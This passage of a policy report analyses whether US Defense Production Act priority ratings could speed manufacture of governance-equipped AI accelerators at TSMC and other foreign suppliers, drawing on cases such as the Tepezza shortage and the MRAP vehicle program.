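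These dates are uncertain. Samsung announced a factory in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 with production due in 2024, then moved full-scale production to 2025. Intel postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. A shortage of skilled workers, slow federal funding and environmental concerns have also caused delays. But strong demand can bring a date forward. TSMC had delayed its second Arizona factory from 2026 to 2028 before orders for AI chips led it to aim for 2027.

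If engineers take one to four years to develop a new governance-equipped accelerator, it might reach production between late 2027 and late 2030. By then, Arizona could plausibly have 3 nm wafers and advanced packaging, but the packaging plants may not be large enough. Filling the notional order in a year would take more than 5,000 packaging wafers a month, and commercial customers will want the same lines.

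Ratings have no legal authority abroad, so until those plants open, the US government will have the most control over the step where priority helps least.

### Moving a design to another foundry

If a government couldn't get enough chips from TSMC, moving the design to Intel or Samsung would require redoing much of the engineering.

Engineers can reuse most of a chip's circuit description with any foundry, but not the physical layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. They build the layout from a library of small standard circuits that works only with one foundry's process, and follow that foundry's rules for the size and spacing of each feature. Intel's 18A process, for example, delivers power through the back of the wafer, while TSMC's 3 nm and 4 nm processes deliver it from the front alongside the signals, so an engineer can't convert one layout into the other by resizing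 it.

Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as the circuits that connect a processor to its memory. The supplier must have a version of each block for the new process, and someone has to test it in silicon. The team then checks the timing of the whole chip again, orders new masks and waits for prototypes. For a large accelerator, this would probably take a year or more. Companies sometimes pay for two versions of a chip. In 2015, Samsung and TSMC both made Apple's A9 iPhone processor, and Apple had to produce a separate layout for each. The two chips were different sizes.

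Packaging has a similar problem. CoWoS commonly puts the dies and memory on one large interposer, while Intel's EMIB joins them with small silicon bridges set into the base of the package. A chip designed for one has its connections in the wrong places for the other.

Inspectors would also have to review the security of a treaty chip's second layout, because either version could contain a hidden backdoor. Some security features, such as the permanent memory that holds a chip's private key, also depend on the manufacturing process, so a feature that resisted attack on a TSMC chip might be easier to break on an Intel one.

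Moving a design is much easier between TSMC factories that run the same process. An N4 design made in Taiwan can be made on the N4 line in Arizona with the same layout, although the customer still has to qualify it there. TSMC will have no 3 nm line in the United States until 2027, and moving a 3 nm design to the Arizona N4 line would require a new layout.

Switching manufacturers would therefore cost the most for a modified version of an existing Nvidia chip, whose layout is already designed for a TSMC process. A new chip has no layout yet, so the government could choose an American manufacturer from the start. Borecraft estimates that Intel's 18A line in Arizona can probably process at most about 40,000 wafers a month. At a 70% yield, the notional order would take a little over a month of the line's full capacity. Intel could also package the chips with EMIB, which would leave memory as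 the main component from abroad.

Intel might take the work without a priority rating. In July 2025, it said it might cancel the Ohio factory if it couldn't find more customers, and the next month the government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the company, according to the Congressional Research Service. The risk is that Intel's yield on an 800 mm² die could be well below 70%, because it has much less experience making large AI processors for other companies than TSMC, which has done so for years. At a 50% yield, the order would grow to 62,500 wafers and take more than six weeks of the line's full output. To guard against this, the government could pay for Intel and TSMC layouts at the same time, but it would have to decide before engineers started the physical design.

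## Do US ratings bind TSMC and other foreign factories?

A priority rating binds TSMC's factories in Arizona, but not its factories in Taiwan or memory plants in South Korea. The US government can probably best reach foreign capacity by placing the rated order with an American company, such as Nvidia, that has already booked some. Otherwise, officials would have to rely on contracts, the goodwill of allied governments, or threats under other laws.

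### Whom the law covers

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act applies to "any person" the President finds capable of performing an order, which could include a company in Taiwan. But the Supreme Court presumes that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and a broad word like "any" is not enough. In *Foley Bros. v. Filardo* (1949), the Court held that a law setting an eight-hour day in "every contract" to which the United States was a party did not cover an American contractor's work in Iraq and Iran. Congress passed the Defense Production Act the following year, so it had reason to know that general wording would not extend the Act abroad.

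The rest of the Act supports the same reading. Congress opened it with findings about the "domestic industrial base" and mentioned foreign events mainly as threats to American supplies. When Congress wanted the Act to help companies abroad, it wrote that into the text. It amended the Act to let businesses in certain foreign countries, including Australia and the United Kingdom, count as domestic sources for Title III funding (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but it has made no similar change to the rating power in Title I.

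*Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), an FAQ from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the regulation covers everyone physically located in the United States, including foreign-owned companies. It does not cover foreign companies abroad or the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A rating therefore binds a Taiwanese-owned factory in Phoenix but not an American-owned factory in Taiwan.

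A future administration could try to rewrite the regulation, but it would have to persuade a court that the statute reaches further. Under *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), if Congress hasn't clearly extended a law abroad, judges ask whether the conduct at the center of the law took place in the United States. For section 101, that conduct is arguably a supplier's decision about whose order to perform first. TSMC makes that decision in Taiwan for its Taiwanese factories, while Nvidia makes it in California for its own customers, even though the chips are made in Taiwan.

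| Who receives the rated order | What the government can enforce | Where enforcement stops |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's Arizona subsidiary | Acceptance of the order and priority at the Phoenix factories | At supplies and packaging from abroad |
| TSMC in Taiwan | Nothing under the Act, though a buyer could sue over a broken contract | At the US border |
| A US designer that still has to buy wafers in Taiwan | The designer's own duties and those of its US suppliers | At the foundry, which receives an unrated order |
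| A US designer with capacity already booked in Taiwan | Probably the designer's choice of which chips to make and whom to supply first | At changes that need TSMC's consent, and at the amount booked |

### An order to TSMC Arizona

TSMC's Arizona subsidiary has to treat a rated order as any American-owned factory would, and it would face the same injunctions and prosecutions if it refused one without a valid reason. It can't refuse an order just because it has never dealt with the customer.

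TSMC's Arizona subsidiary might argue that it doesn't sell wafers to outsiders. TSMC runs its factories as one network, and the parent company largely decides which plant makes which chips. If the subsidiary's only customer were its parent, it could claim it had no regular terms of sale for anyone else. A court would probably reject this argument, because any manufacturer could then escape the Defense Production Act by selling through a foreign affiliate. An agency could also send the order to TSMC's sales company in California, but that company has no production lines to reschedule.

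Enforcement gets harder when the Arizona factory needs something from abroad. The factory must pass the rating to American suppliers, such as those of gases and chemicals, but not to a supplier of blank wafers in Japan or a mask shop in Taiwan. Until packaging plants open in Arizona, the finished dies must also go to Taiwan for packaging, where they have no legal priority. The parent company could slow the work without breaking US law, perhaps by being slow to send engineers or qualify the new design in Phoenix. American officials would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary delay.

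TSMC could also reduce the disruption that a rated order in Arizona causes its other customers. If the order displaced Apple's chips, TSMC could make some of them in Taiwan on a line that runs the same process. Those chips would no longer be American-made, but Apple might still get them nearly on time if the Taiwanese line had room. The rated order would then have used Taiwanese capacity indirectly, with TSMC's cooperation.

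The Act's protection from damages covers delays that result "directly or indirectly" from obeying a rating, so it might also protect the parent company if a customer sued the parent in an American court over a delay in Phoenix. But a Taiwanese court would not have to apply the Act.

### An order to the parent in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that they may not use rated orders to buy from foreign suppliers. If an agency sent a rated order to TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu, TSMC could treat it as an ordinary offer. It could decline, or accept without rescheduling other customers' orders. If it accepted and then delivered late, the buyer could sue for breach of contract but could not demand priority over other customers.

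TSMC does enough business in the United States that American courts could probably hear some claims against it, but that would not by itself mean the Defense Production Act applies to its factories abroad. The government would also have difficulty punishing TSMC's Arizona subsidiary for its parent's refusal of a rated order, because the subsidiary is a separate legal person and would have broken no rule.

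TSMC could choose to honor the rating anyway. When an American company's foreign subsidiary follows ratings as a matter of company policy, the bureau calls this a business decision and warns that the Act's protection against customers' claims would not apply. If TSMC delayed a customer's chips in Taiwan to fill a rated order, that customer might likewise be able to claim damages. Before agreeing, TSMC would want either contracts that let it change delivery dates or a promise from the US government to cover its losses.

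### Passing a rating from a US designer to a foreign supplier

A US designer that accepts a rated order must also rate its own orders to suppliers, but only to those located in the United States. Its orders for wafers and packaging from TSMC in Taiwan, and for memory from SK Hynix in South Korea, would be unrated. The priority rating would therefore not reach any of the steps most likely to delay AI chip production.

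The designer would still have to order parts in good time, and it can't accept a rated order on condition that the parts arrive. The delivery date it offers will depend on what TSMC and the memory makers have promised. If TSMC then falls behind and the designer has done what it could, the government can't prosecute anyone for the delay.

The rating can take effect again when a foreign supplier buys something from the United States. Under the eCFR text, a foreign company helping to make a product for a US agency can ask the Defense Department for authority to rate its purchases from the United States. If the Defense Department endorses the request, the Commerce Department decides whether to grant it. The company's country doesn't need a special arrangement with the Defense Department, so TSMC could apply from Taiwan.

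US officials could offer TSMC priority ratings for equipment it buys from American suppliers. Suppose TSMC wanted to add packaging lines for governance-equipped accelerators and was waiting for inspection machines from a California toolmaker. A rating could move TSMC up the toolmaker's queue, although production equipment needs specific authorization. In return, TSMC might agree to give the accelerators priority on the new lines, and could make that promise in an enforceable contract.

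American-owned factories abroad are a harder case. Micron's memory plants in Taiwan and Japan are outside the regulation, but an agency could send the rated order to Micron's headquarters in Idaho. Micron could answer that no rule requires it to instruct its foreign subsidiaries. The government could reply that Micron sells the memory and decides in Idaho which customers to supply first. This reply is stronger for finished memory stacks, which Micron can ship to any customer whose chips use them, than for a Taiwanese plant's production schedule.

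A foreign court might also intervene. In 1965, the US Treasury told the American trailer maker Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from completing an order bound for China. Minority directors went to court in France, and the judges appointed a temporary administrator to run the subsidiary so that it could deliver the order.

### Redirecting capacity that a US designer has already booked

A rating doesn't have to bind TSMC to be effective if the American company that receives it has already reserved the capacity it needs there. If Nvidia could not otherwise fill a rated order for governance-equipped accelerators on time, it would have to ask TSMC to start wafers for that design instead of an ordinary one.

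The regulation's text gives the government a good argument. A supplier must schedule its operations, "including the acquisition of all needed production items," to meet the dates on its rated orders, and the wafers and memory Nvidia has booked are production items it is acquiring. If Nvidia objected that the government was really rescheduling a factory in Taiwan, the government could point out that TSMC would process the same number of wafers, probably at about the same price, and that TSMC's other customers would keep their places. Only Nvidia's own customers would wait, and Nvidia would decide in California which ones.

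Commerce's published guidance doesn't address booked capacity abroad, so this conclusion is an inference from the text. For more certainty, officials could issue an allocation directive requiring Nvidia to use a specified share of its bookings for the governance-equipped design. That would invite the objection that Commerce was allocating a Taiwanese facility, to which the government would answer that it was allocating an American company's contractual rights.

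American companies hold most of the world's packaging and memory capacity for AI chips, and Nvidia alone could probably fill an order for a million accelerators. If Nvidia kept its 2025 share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, it would have about 77,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Spread over a year, the order would take about 5,300 wafers a month, or 7% of that. It would also take roughly 12% of Nvidia's memory supply, judging by the company's 2025 share and late-2025 production.

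The Bureau of Industry and Security takes the view that it can't compel a company to produce an item it doesn't supply, so a rated order couldn't use Nvidia's bookings at TSMC until Nvidia had a governance-equipped accelerator and was willing to sell it. A start-up with a finished design couldn't simply take over the bookings either, because Nvidia sells chips and would say that it doesn't supply places in TSMC's queue.

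Nvidia's contracts with TSMC could also delay or prevent a switch to a different chip. Nvidia couldn't use a booking for 3 nm wafers to make a 4 nm design, and TSMC might need several months' notice before it could switch. TSMC might also have a contractual right to refuse the change, although it would have little reason to if the wafers were equally profitable.

Lawyers would have to check which company signed the contracts. Multinationals often buy through affiliates abroad, and if a Singapore affiliate had signed them, Nvidia could argue that the regulation didn't apply to the affiliate. The government would respond that managers in California told the affiliate what to buy. Nvidia's foreign customers might also sue in their own courts, where the Act might do little to protect Nvidia from damages.

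A company could try to avoid rated orders by moving future bookings to a foreign affiliate before any arrived. Officials could make this less attractive by promising early to take only a modest share of each designer's capacity and to spread orders across several designers.

### Security of supply arrangements

The Pentagon has security of supply arrangements with some foreign governments. These let the Defense Department ask companies in a partner country to prioritize its defense orders, and let the partner ask the same of American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021). The network has grown quickly. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014), Commerce named six partners: Australia, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

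The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, currently lists 18 countries. The additions are Denmark, Estonia, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and Spain. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department. Taiwan is not on the list.

| Place | What it contributes to AI chips | Arrangement with the Pentagon | Industry code of conduct on the official list |
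|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most leading-node wafers and advanced packaging, some memory | No | No |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Yes | No |
| Japan | Materials, production equipment and some memory | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers | Yes | Yes, with a list of participating companies |

Under a code of conduct, companies promise to make every reasonable effort to give US defense orders priority. They join voluntarily, according to the Department of Defense's announcement of its arrangement with Estonia. The governments' own commitments are also loose. Defense and Munitions' *DOD, Republic of Korea Ministry of National Defense enter Security of Supply* describes the arrangement with South Korea as "non-binding".

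Suppose a US contractor with a rated Defense Department order needs memory from SK Hynix by June. The contractor would ask the Pentagon office in charge of Title I for help. Because South Korea has no code of conduct on the list, the Pentagon would ask the South Korean defense ministry to urge SK Hynix to give the order priority. SK Hynix could agree, offer part of the memory or refuse, and the US government could not fine it for refusing. In a country with a code, the contractor could instead ask a participating company directly.

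This process probably works best for small orders. A memory maker might willingly supply a few thousand stacks for a radar program, but a million accelerators would need about 8 million stacks. SK Hynix has already promised much of its output to others, so it could make every reasonable effort and still deliver very little. Nvidia's existing memory bookings would be a more dependable source.

The arrangements also cover only Defense Department contracts, subcontracts and orders. If the Energy Department bought the chips for one of its laboratories, its rating might be valid at home, but it could not use the arrangements to get help abroad. This is another reason for the Defense Department to be the buyer, besides the stronger legal case for military programs.

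Reciprocity gives partner governments some reason to help. South Korea and Japan both buy American weapons and may want priority for their own orders one day. But they could also ask for something in return for meeting a very large request, such as a share of the verifiable chips.

The United States could seek a similar arrangement with Taiwan. The two have no formal diplomatic relations, but they make agreements through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides that US laws referring to foreign countries apply to Taiwan. The larger difficulty would be political, because China would object to a new defense agreement with Taiwan, perhaps while negotiating with Washington over AI.

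### Tariffs, subsidies and export controls

The US government has other ways to pressure TSMC, some much stronger than a $10,000 fine, but none was designed to reorder a factory's schedule.

Tariffs are the bluntest form of US leverage over foreign chipmakers. In January 2025, President Trump promised tariffs on foreign chips to bring production back to the United States, according to The Washington Times (2025). A year later, the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on Taiwanese semiconductor investment in the United States, which Modern Diplomacy's *The Triangular Fortress in U.S.-Taiwan Relations* (2026) values at $500 billion. A trade agreement followed in February, and the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes substantial tariff reductions alongside investment and purchases in key sectors.

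These deals suggest that Taiwan will make large commitments to protect its access to the American market. Washington could ask for priority for governance-equipped accelerators in a later round of talks. Its tariff threat would be weaker than it was before the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs, but the President could still use section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. However, American companies buy most of the AI chips that TSMC makes, so a heavy tariff would hurt them before it changed TSMC's production priorities.

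The US government has also pressured TSMC without getting everything it wanted. *Semiconductor Tariffs as Policy Whiplash* recounts how the Trump administration pressed the company to partner with Intel and rescue its foundry business. In April 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company wasn't discussing a joint venture with anyone. TSMC has been more willing to build factories in Arizona, which also serve its customers there.

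The government can set more precise terms through subsidies. The Biden administration awarded TSMC $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In return, TSMC accepted limits on its expansion in China, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025). A new award could require the parent company to give rated orders priority in Taiwan, and the government could recover the money if the company didn't comply.

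The European Union has already used subsidies in this way. Its Chips Act lets the European Commission send priority-rated orders to certain chip factories in the EU during a declared supply crisis, and TSMC's joint venture in Dresden agreed to fill such orders as a condition of German aid. But that agreement covers only the Dresden plant. TSMC would charge much more for a promise covering its most advanced lines in Taiwan, and the $6.6 billion US subsidy is already small compared with its spending in Arizona.

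Unlike ratings, export controls can bind chipmakers in Taiwan, because Congress and the Commerce Department wrote them to cover chips made abroad with American tools or software. The Global Taiwan Institute notes that TSMC quickly cut off Huawei when Commerce used the controls against the Chinese company. But the controls only let the US government forbid shipments, not order TSMC to make something.

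A ban could still free capacity. If Commerce stopped TSMC from shipping ordinary accelerators to certain countries, buyers there would either cancel their orders or switch to governance-equipped chips. But officials would have little control over who took the freed capacity, and a phone company could book it first.

Export licenses give the US a less overt way to apply pressure. Commerce withdrew TSMC's open-ended permission to bring American tools to its older-generation factory in Nanjing, China, in 2025 and then granted a one-year license. It did the same with Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories. Those factories matter much more to the two South Korean memory makers than Nanjing does to TSMC, so the threat of a slow renewal might influence those companies more than a request under a security of supply arrangement would.

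TSMC also depends on the United States for customers and equipment. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor Nationalism and the Global Chip Supply Chain* names Apple, Nvidia and Qualcomm among TSMC's customers. North American companies provided roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply it with machines that it would struggle to replace. But American customers also depend on TSMC, because they cannot get most of their leading-node wafers elsewhere. Cutting off the machines would reduce the supply of the chips that the program is meant to speed up.

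### Taiwan's interests and the risk of retaliation

Taiwan's government has reasons to help. It relies on the United States for weapons, including an $11 billion package announced in December 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy. AmCham Taiwan's *The New Context of U.S.-Taiwan Security Cooperation* (2026) reports that Congress has also approved $1 billion a year for the Taiwan Security Cooperation Initiative. A Taiwanese president would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the White House outright.

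But Taiwan also has reasons to protect TSMC's independence. TSMC became the world's foundry partly because customers trusted it to treat them fairly. If Washington could push one order to the front, customers in Europe and Japan would wonder what else it could do. Many Taiwanese also see their chip industry as protection against China, since other countries would suffer if an attack stopped production. They may resist any demand that looks like a step toward moving the industry to the United States. Taiwan reviews its chipmakers' large overseas investments and tries to keep the newest processes at home, which limits how much advanced production TSMC can shift to Arizona, where ratings apply.

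In a military crisis, Taiwan might want the same factories for itself. Its mobilization law lets the government direct industry in wartime, and an American rating would not override the government's orders.

Foreign governments have resisted US attempts to direct companies on their territory. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American ones, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. France ordered a company to deliver anyway, and a Dutch court made a subsidiary of an American company complete its contract. Reagan lifted the restrictions in November, after less than five months. He was using export controls, and the US had a much better case for applying those abroad than it has for the Defense Production Act.

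Other governments today could retaliate by copying the United States. If it demanded priority at factories in Taiwan, the European Union might demand priority for European buyers of Dutch lithography machines, or South Korea might reserve memory for its own AI companies. A program for governance-equipped accelerators needs supplies from all of these places, so it could lose more from this retaliation than it gained from one successful demand. China could also retaliate, for example by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers use, but it would have less reason to do so if it had signed the AI agreement and wanted the chips installed.

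An AI agreement could include production commitments. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could sign it and promise to supply memory, materials or machines by certain dates. China would probably refuse to sign beside Taiwan as an equal, but negotiators could give Taiwan a label similar to "separate customs territory", which it uses in the World Trade Organization, or put its commitments in a side agreement with the United States. Taiwan's government could then use Taiwanese law to make TSMC fulfill those commitments.

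## What happened when ratings were placed on scarce commercial capacity?

In past shortages, priority ratings moved orders forward within weeks, and in at least one case another company's customers went without as a result. Ratings did much less to raise total output. When production of scarce goods grew quickly, as it did for armored vehicles in 2007 and respirators in 2020, most of the growth seems to have come from money and more equipment.

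There is no precedent for a large rated order for commercial AI chips. The closest comparison is probably what happened at a drug factory in Indiana, where a contract manufacturer cancelled one customer's booked production slots to make room for vaccines.

### Ratings in a normal year

The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year. In *Defense Production Act*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported more than 2.5 million ratings from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, about 2.1 million of them from the Pentagon. The Pentagon's figure is a rough estimate based on its prime contracts, so it probably leaves out the many orders that contractors then rated for their own suppliers. Nearly all the ratings were for military goods.

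Officials told GAO that agencies can't see when a company has moved other work aside for a rated order, so nobody knows how many of these ratings changed a factory's schedule. Some ratings never reach the lower tiers of the supply chain, partly because vendors don't know they have to pass them on.

Ratings are used routinely, so a rating on a chip order would be legally ordinary. But routine use provides little evidence of how a factory would handle an order that needed half a month of TSMC's packaging capacity. Evidence about displacement has to come from cases where a rated order took capacity that someone else clearly needed.

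### The Tepezza shortage

Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, the only drug that US regulators had approved for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision. Horizon paid a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to turn the drug substance into finished vials. Catalent also did this for COVID-19 vaccines.

In December 2020, Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop and produce vaccines quickly, used the Defense Production Act to give certain vaccine work priority at Catalent. Catalent then cancelled production slots it had guaranteed by contract to Horizon Therapeutics. Horizon announced the disruption on December 17 and called it short-term (Horizon Therapeutics, 2020).

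Horizon asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve larger batches so that it could get more vials from each slot it still had, and the agency agreed on March 30, 2021. On an earnings call, Horizon said it had begun relaunching Tepezza in mid-April, about four months after the announcement. CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months. One of them, Vicki Grant of Minnesota, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March, her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways.

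Tepezza's sales fell to $2.1 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to Zacks, an investment research firm. Horizon's filings don't isolate the sales lost to the shortage, but they allow a rough estimate. The drug brought in more than $800 million in 2020, or over $200 million a quarter on average. Horizon Therapeutics (2021) reported sales of $453.3 million for the second quarter of 2021, after supplies resumed. The shortage therefore probably cost between $200 million and $450 million in first-quarter sales. The loss was likely more than $200 million, because Tepezza was new in 2020 and its sales were still climbing, but it may have been less than $450 million, because some patients who couldn't start treatment in the winter would have started in the spring.

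Some of those sales were only postponed. Horizon Therapeutics' *2021 Annual Report* reports Tepezza sales of $1.66 billion, double the 2020 total.

The evidence that the rating caused the shortage is unusually good. Horizon had a contract for the slots, lost them just after the government's order, and sold almost nothing until it found a way around the loss. Outsiders know this largely because Horizon had to explain the missing sales to its investors. A privately owned customer might have suffered just as much without the public learning of it.

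It is harder to tell how much the rating helped the vaccines. Operation Warp Speed also spent more than $18 billion on developing and buying doses and another $1.5 billion on expanding contract manufacturing, according to FreightWaves. Catalent might have made room for a customer spending that much even without the rating. But without the Act's protection from damages, it would have had to think harder about breaking its promise to Horizon.

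Operation Warp Speed's senior counsel, Gregory Gillette, told DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, that officials approved a rating only after fully understanding its second- and third-order effects. If they knew about Tepezza, they may have considered four months without an eye drug acceptable during a pandemic that was killing thousands of Americans a day. Officials would find it harder to justify a similar shortage for treaty chips unless the danger from AI looked similarly immediate.

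Like Catalent, a chip foundry sells slots on shared production lines to customers who bring their own products, and it can reassign a slot until work on it begins. In both industries, losing one production step is enough to stop sales. Another company, AGC Biologics, made Tepezza's drug substance, but it was of little use to patients until it was put in vials. A chip designer with finished dies but no packaging would be in the same position.

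Catalent's choice also shows how unevenly the burden can fall. A foundry could likewise choose to put most of the loss on one company, more likely a start-up than Apple or Nvidia.

A chip designer would have fewer ways to recover than Horizon did. Horizon got more Tepezza from each manufacturing slot after about three months and had added a second manufacturer by the end of 2021. A chip designer can't ask for a bigger wafer, and moving a large accelerator to another foundry would probably take a year or more. The designer might also lose its customers for good. Patients waited for Tepezza because no other approved drug existed, but a data-center company whose accelerators are four months late can often buy a rival's.

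The government could enforce its order at Catalent's plant because it was in Indiana, but most of the equivalent chip packaging lines are in Taiwan.

### What ratings did for the rest of the pandemic response

By September 2021, federal agencies had placed 73 ratings on pandemic-related contracts and orders, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The first ratings mostly covered respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies. Later ratings covered vaccines, treatments and tests, along with inputs such as syringes and vials.

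| Supplies | Ratings, March 2020 to September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Respirators, ventilators and similar medical supplies | 25 |
| Syringes, vials, equipment and other vaccine supplies | 20 |
| Vaccines and treatments | 17 |
| Tests | 11 |

Most companies told GAO that the ratings had helped. When demand for meltblown fabric, the filter material in respirators, jumped in spring 2020, one company used a rated order to ensure the fabric arrived in time to meet its own delivery date. Vaccine makers said that ratings kept their supplies steady, though one warned that the ratings could leave fewer supplies for other lifesaving medicines, such as the seasonal flu vaccine.

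GAO's evidence doesn't include companies that, like Horizon, lost capacity to rated orders. GAO heard from six vaccine makers and from six companies that had rated contracts, government funding or both, and it cautions that the sample can't represent industry as a whole.

Ratings also became less useful as more companies got them. Meltblown fabric goes into both respirators and ventilators, and at one point more than 10 companies with ratings were trying to buy it at once. Officials had to help them find other suppliers and production methods. By December 2020 the government had also rated 18 vaccine contracts, yet manufacturers said they sometimes waited weeks for critical ingredients, FreightWaves reports.

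High-bandwidth memory could become a bottleneck for a chip program, as meltblown fabric was for respirators during the pandemic. If the government rated orders from four designers of governance-equipped accelerators, all four would need memory from the same three manufacturers, and the ratings would not determine whose orders came first. Officials would do better to add up the program's memory needs before placing any ratings. During the pandemic, they learned to do this as they went along. Several agencies began meeting in the spring of 2020 to discuss how ratings affected supply chains, and the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a template for assessing the effects of each request. Later meetings considered questions such as whether rated orders of liquid oxygen for hospitals would leave enough for water treatment plants and rocket launches.

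Agencies placed priority ratings on orders for more than 800 million N95 respirators, and the ratings determined who got them first. US production also rose, from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021, but GAO attributes that increase to four government-backed expansion projects, which added more than 50 million a month, and to manufacturers' own investments.

Chip capacity can't grow as fast as respirator capacity did. Respirator makers enlarged their buildings and installed or upgraded machines, and output rose sixfold in 14 months. Getting the equipment alone for a new chip packaging line takes months, and building a new leading-node factory takes years. A chip program would therefore depend on taking capacity from other customers for much longer than the respirator program did.

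Ratings on vaccine inputs also caused friction abroad. In April 2021, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. US officials denied that any embargo existed, but American suppliers of bags and filters had to fill rated domestic orders first. That June, the administration removed the ratings from three vaccines that the FDA hadn't authorized, so that suppliers could decide which orders to fill. Bown (2022) credits the rated contracts and the wider effort around them with hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but notes that plants in the European Union and India soon produced more than American plants.

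The same thing could happen with chipmaking machines. If American toolmakers had to put rated orders for US factories first, TSMC and SK Hynix might wait longer for the equipment they need to expand. A program that depended on Taiwanese packaging and South Korean memory could therefore delay its own supplies.

### Mine-resistant vehicles in 2007

The Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicle, or MRAP, is the usual example of a rating that worked. In early 2007, roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, and the Pentagon wanted thousands of heavily armored trucks. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the program a DX rating on June 1. The rating gave the program priority access to critical materials such as tires and steel, as Rutherford reported in *Gates Approves DX Rating for MRAP* (2007).

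Manufacturers produced 60 vehicles in May 2007 and 1,187 in December, judging by the cumulative totals that Sullivan (2009) presented to Congress for GAO in *Defense Acquisitions*. It is unclear how much of this twentyfold increase was due to the DX rating, because the Pentagon did several other things at the same time. Its officials were careful about how much they credited to the rating. Young, Greenwalt and Hoover (2007) told Congress that DX ratings give access to scarce resources but "do not resolve fundamental production capacity shortfalls".

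In July 2007, a month after Gates approved the rating, manufacturers could make fewer than 1,000 suitable tires a month. Even if the program had received all of them, it could have equipped at most 250 four-wheeled vehicles a month, with no spares. To build more than 1,000 vehicles a month, the Pentagon increased tire production by bringing in Goodyear as a second supplier alongside Michelin and having both companies add molds.

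| Item | Before | After | What raised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tires per month | Fewer than 1,000 (July 2007) | About 17,000 (expected in January 2008) | A second manufacturer and more molds |
| Specialty steel per month | 8,400 tons (start of the program) | 20,900 tons (November 2007) | Investment by steelmakers, slightly relaxed specifications and waivers of domestic-source rules |
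| Finished vehicles per month | 60 (May 2007) | 1,187 (December 2007) | Several manufacturers, more tires and steel, and priority for materials |

The rating probably mattered more for steel. American mills made about 8 million tons of steel a month, but only a few plants could make the armor plate and thin hardened steel that the vehicles needed. Until those plants expanded, programs competed for the plate, and a DX rating put the MRAP ahead of military vehicles with DO ratings. Young and colleagues acknowledged that demand for specialty steel caused spot shortages in other defense programs, which a special task force had to manage.

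Funding explains much of the rest of the outcome. Congress provided about $22.7 billion for more than 16,000 vehicles, or roughly $1.4 million each. The Pentagon signed contracts with nine companies and then dropped two, one for missing its delivery date and the other because its vehicles failed to meet minimum requirements. Some manufacturers bought steel and parts at their own risk before they had orders. The rating may have encouraged them by showing how badly the Pentagon wanted the vehicles, but the size of the budget showed that too.

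Sullivan credits the DX rating with giving contractors access to more critical materials than they would have had without it. But he says the biggest difference between the MRAP and slower programs was that the Pentagon asked only for what existing technology could deliver. Nobody has estimated how many vehicles the program would have built without the rating. The tire figures suggest that the rating alone could not have raised output much above 250 a month.

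A chip program could copy some of the MRAP program's approach. Priority ratings help most where supply is narrow, and advanced packaging is a tiny part of chipmaking, just as specialty steel was a tiny part of a huge industry. A chip program could also favor proven technology. An existing accelerator with new firmware would be much closer to the MRAP than a new architecture would, because manufacturers could start production almost at once.

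Competition between suppliers would help less with chips than it did with vehicles. The nine vehicle companies had their own factories, so each contract could add production capacity, but nine chip designers would mostly send their orders to TSMC. A second source of tires took about half a year to arrange, and a second foundry would probably take at least twice as long.

The Pentagon also sent vehicles to Iraq before it had finished testing them and then fixed problems as they appeared. A treaty program couldn't overlap testing and deployment to the same extent, because nobody can rewire a security block inside a finished chip the way workers can add armor to a truck, and a rival government would want its inspectors to approve the design before it relied on the first chip.

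### The chip shortage of 2021

Officials once faced a severe shortage of commercial chips and chose not to use ratings to end it. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began. By the time car sales recovered, foundries had sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. Carmakers had to stop assembly lines, and the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast in September 2021 that the shortage would cost them $210 billion in revenue that year.

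American officials began by urging Taiwan to get more chips to carmakers, as did German and Japanese officials. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in May that she was pressing TSMC to give American automakers priority. TSMC moved some capacity to automotive chips and said in July that it expected to make nearly 60% more microcontrollers, the small processors that run a car's systems, than in 2020.

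In September, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers to report their inventories, order backlogs and bottlenecks by November 8. The request was voluntary, but Raimondo warned that she might compel answers if companies didn't cooperate, and the White House considered using the Act's information-gathering power to do so.

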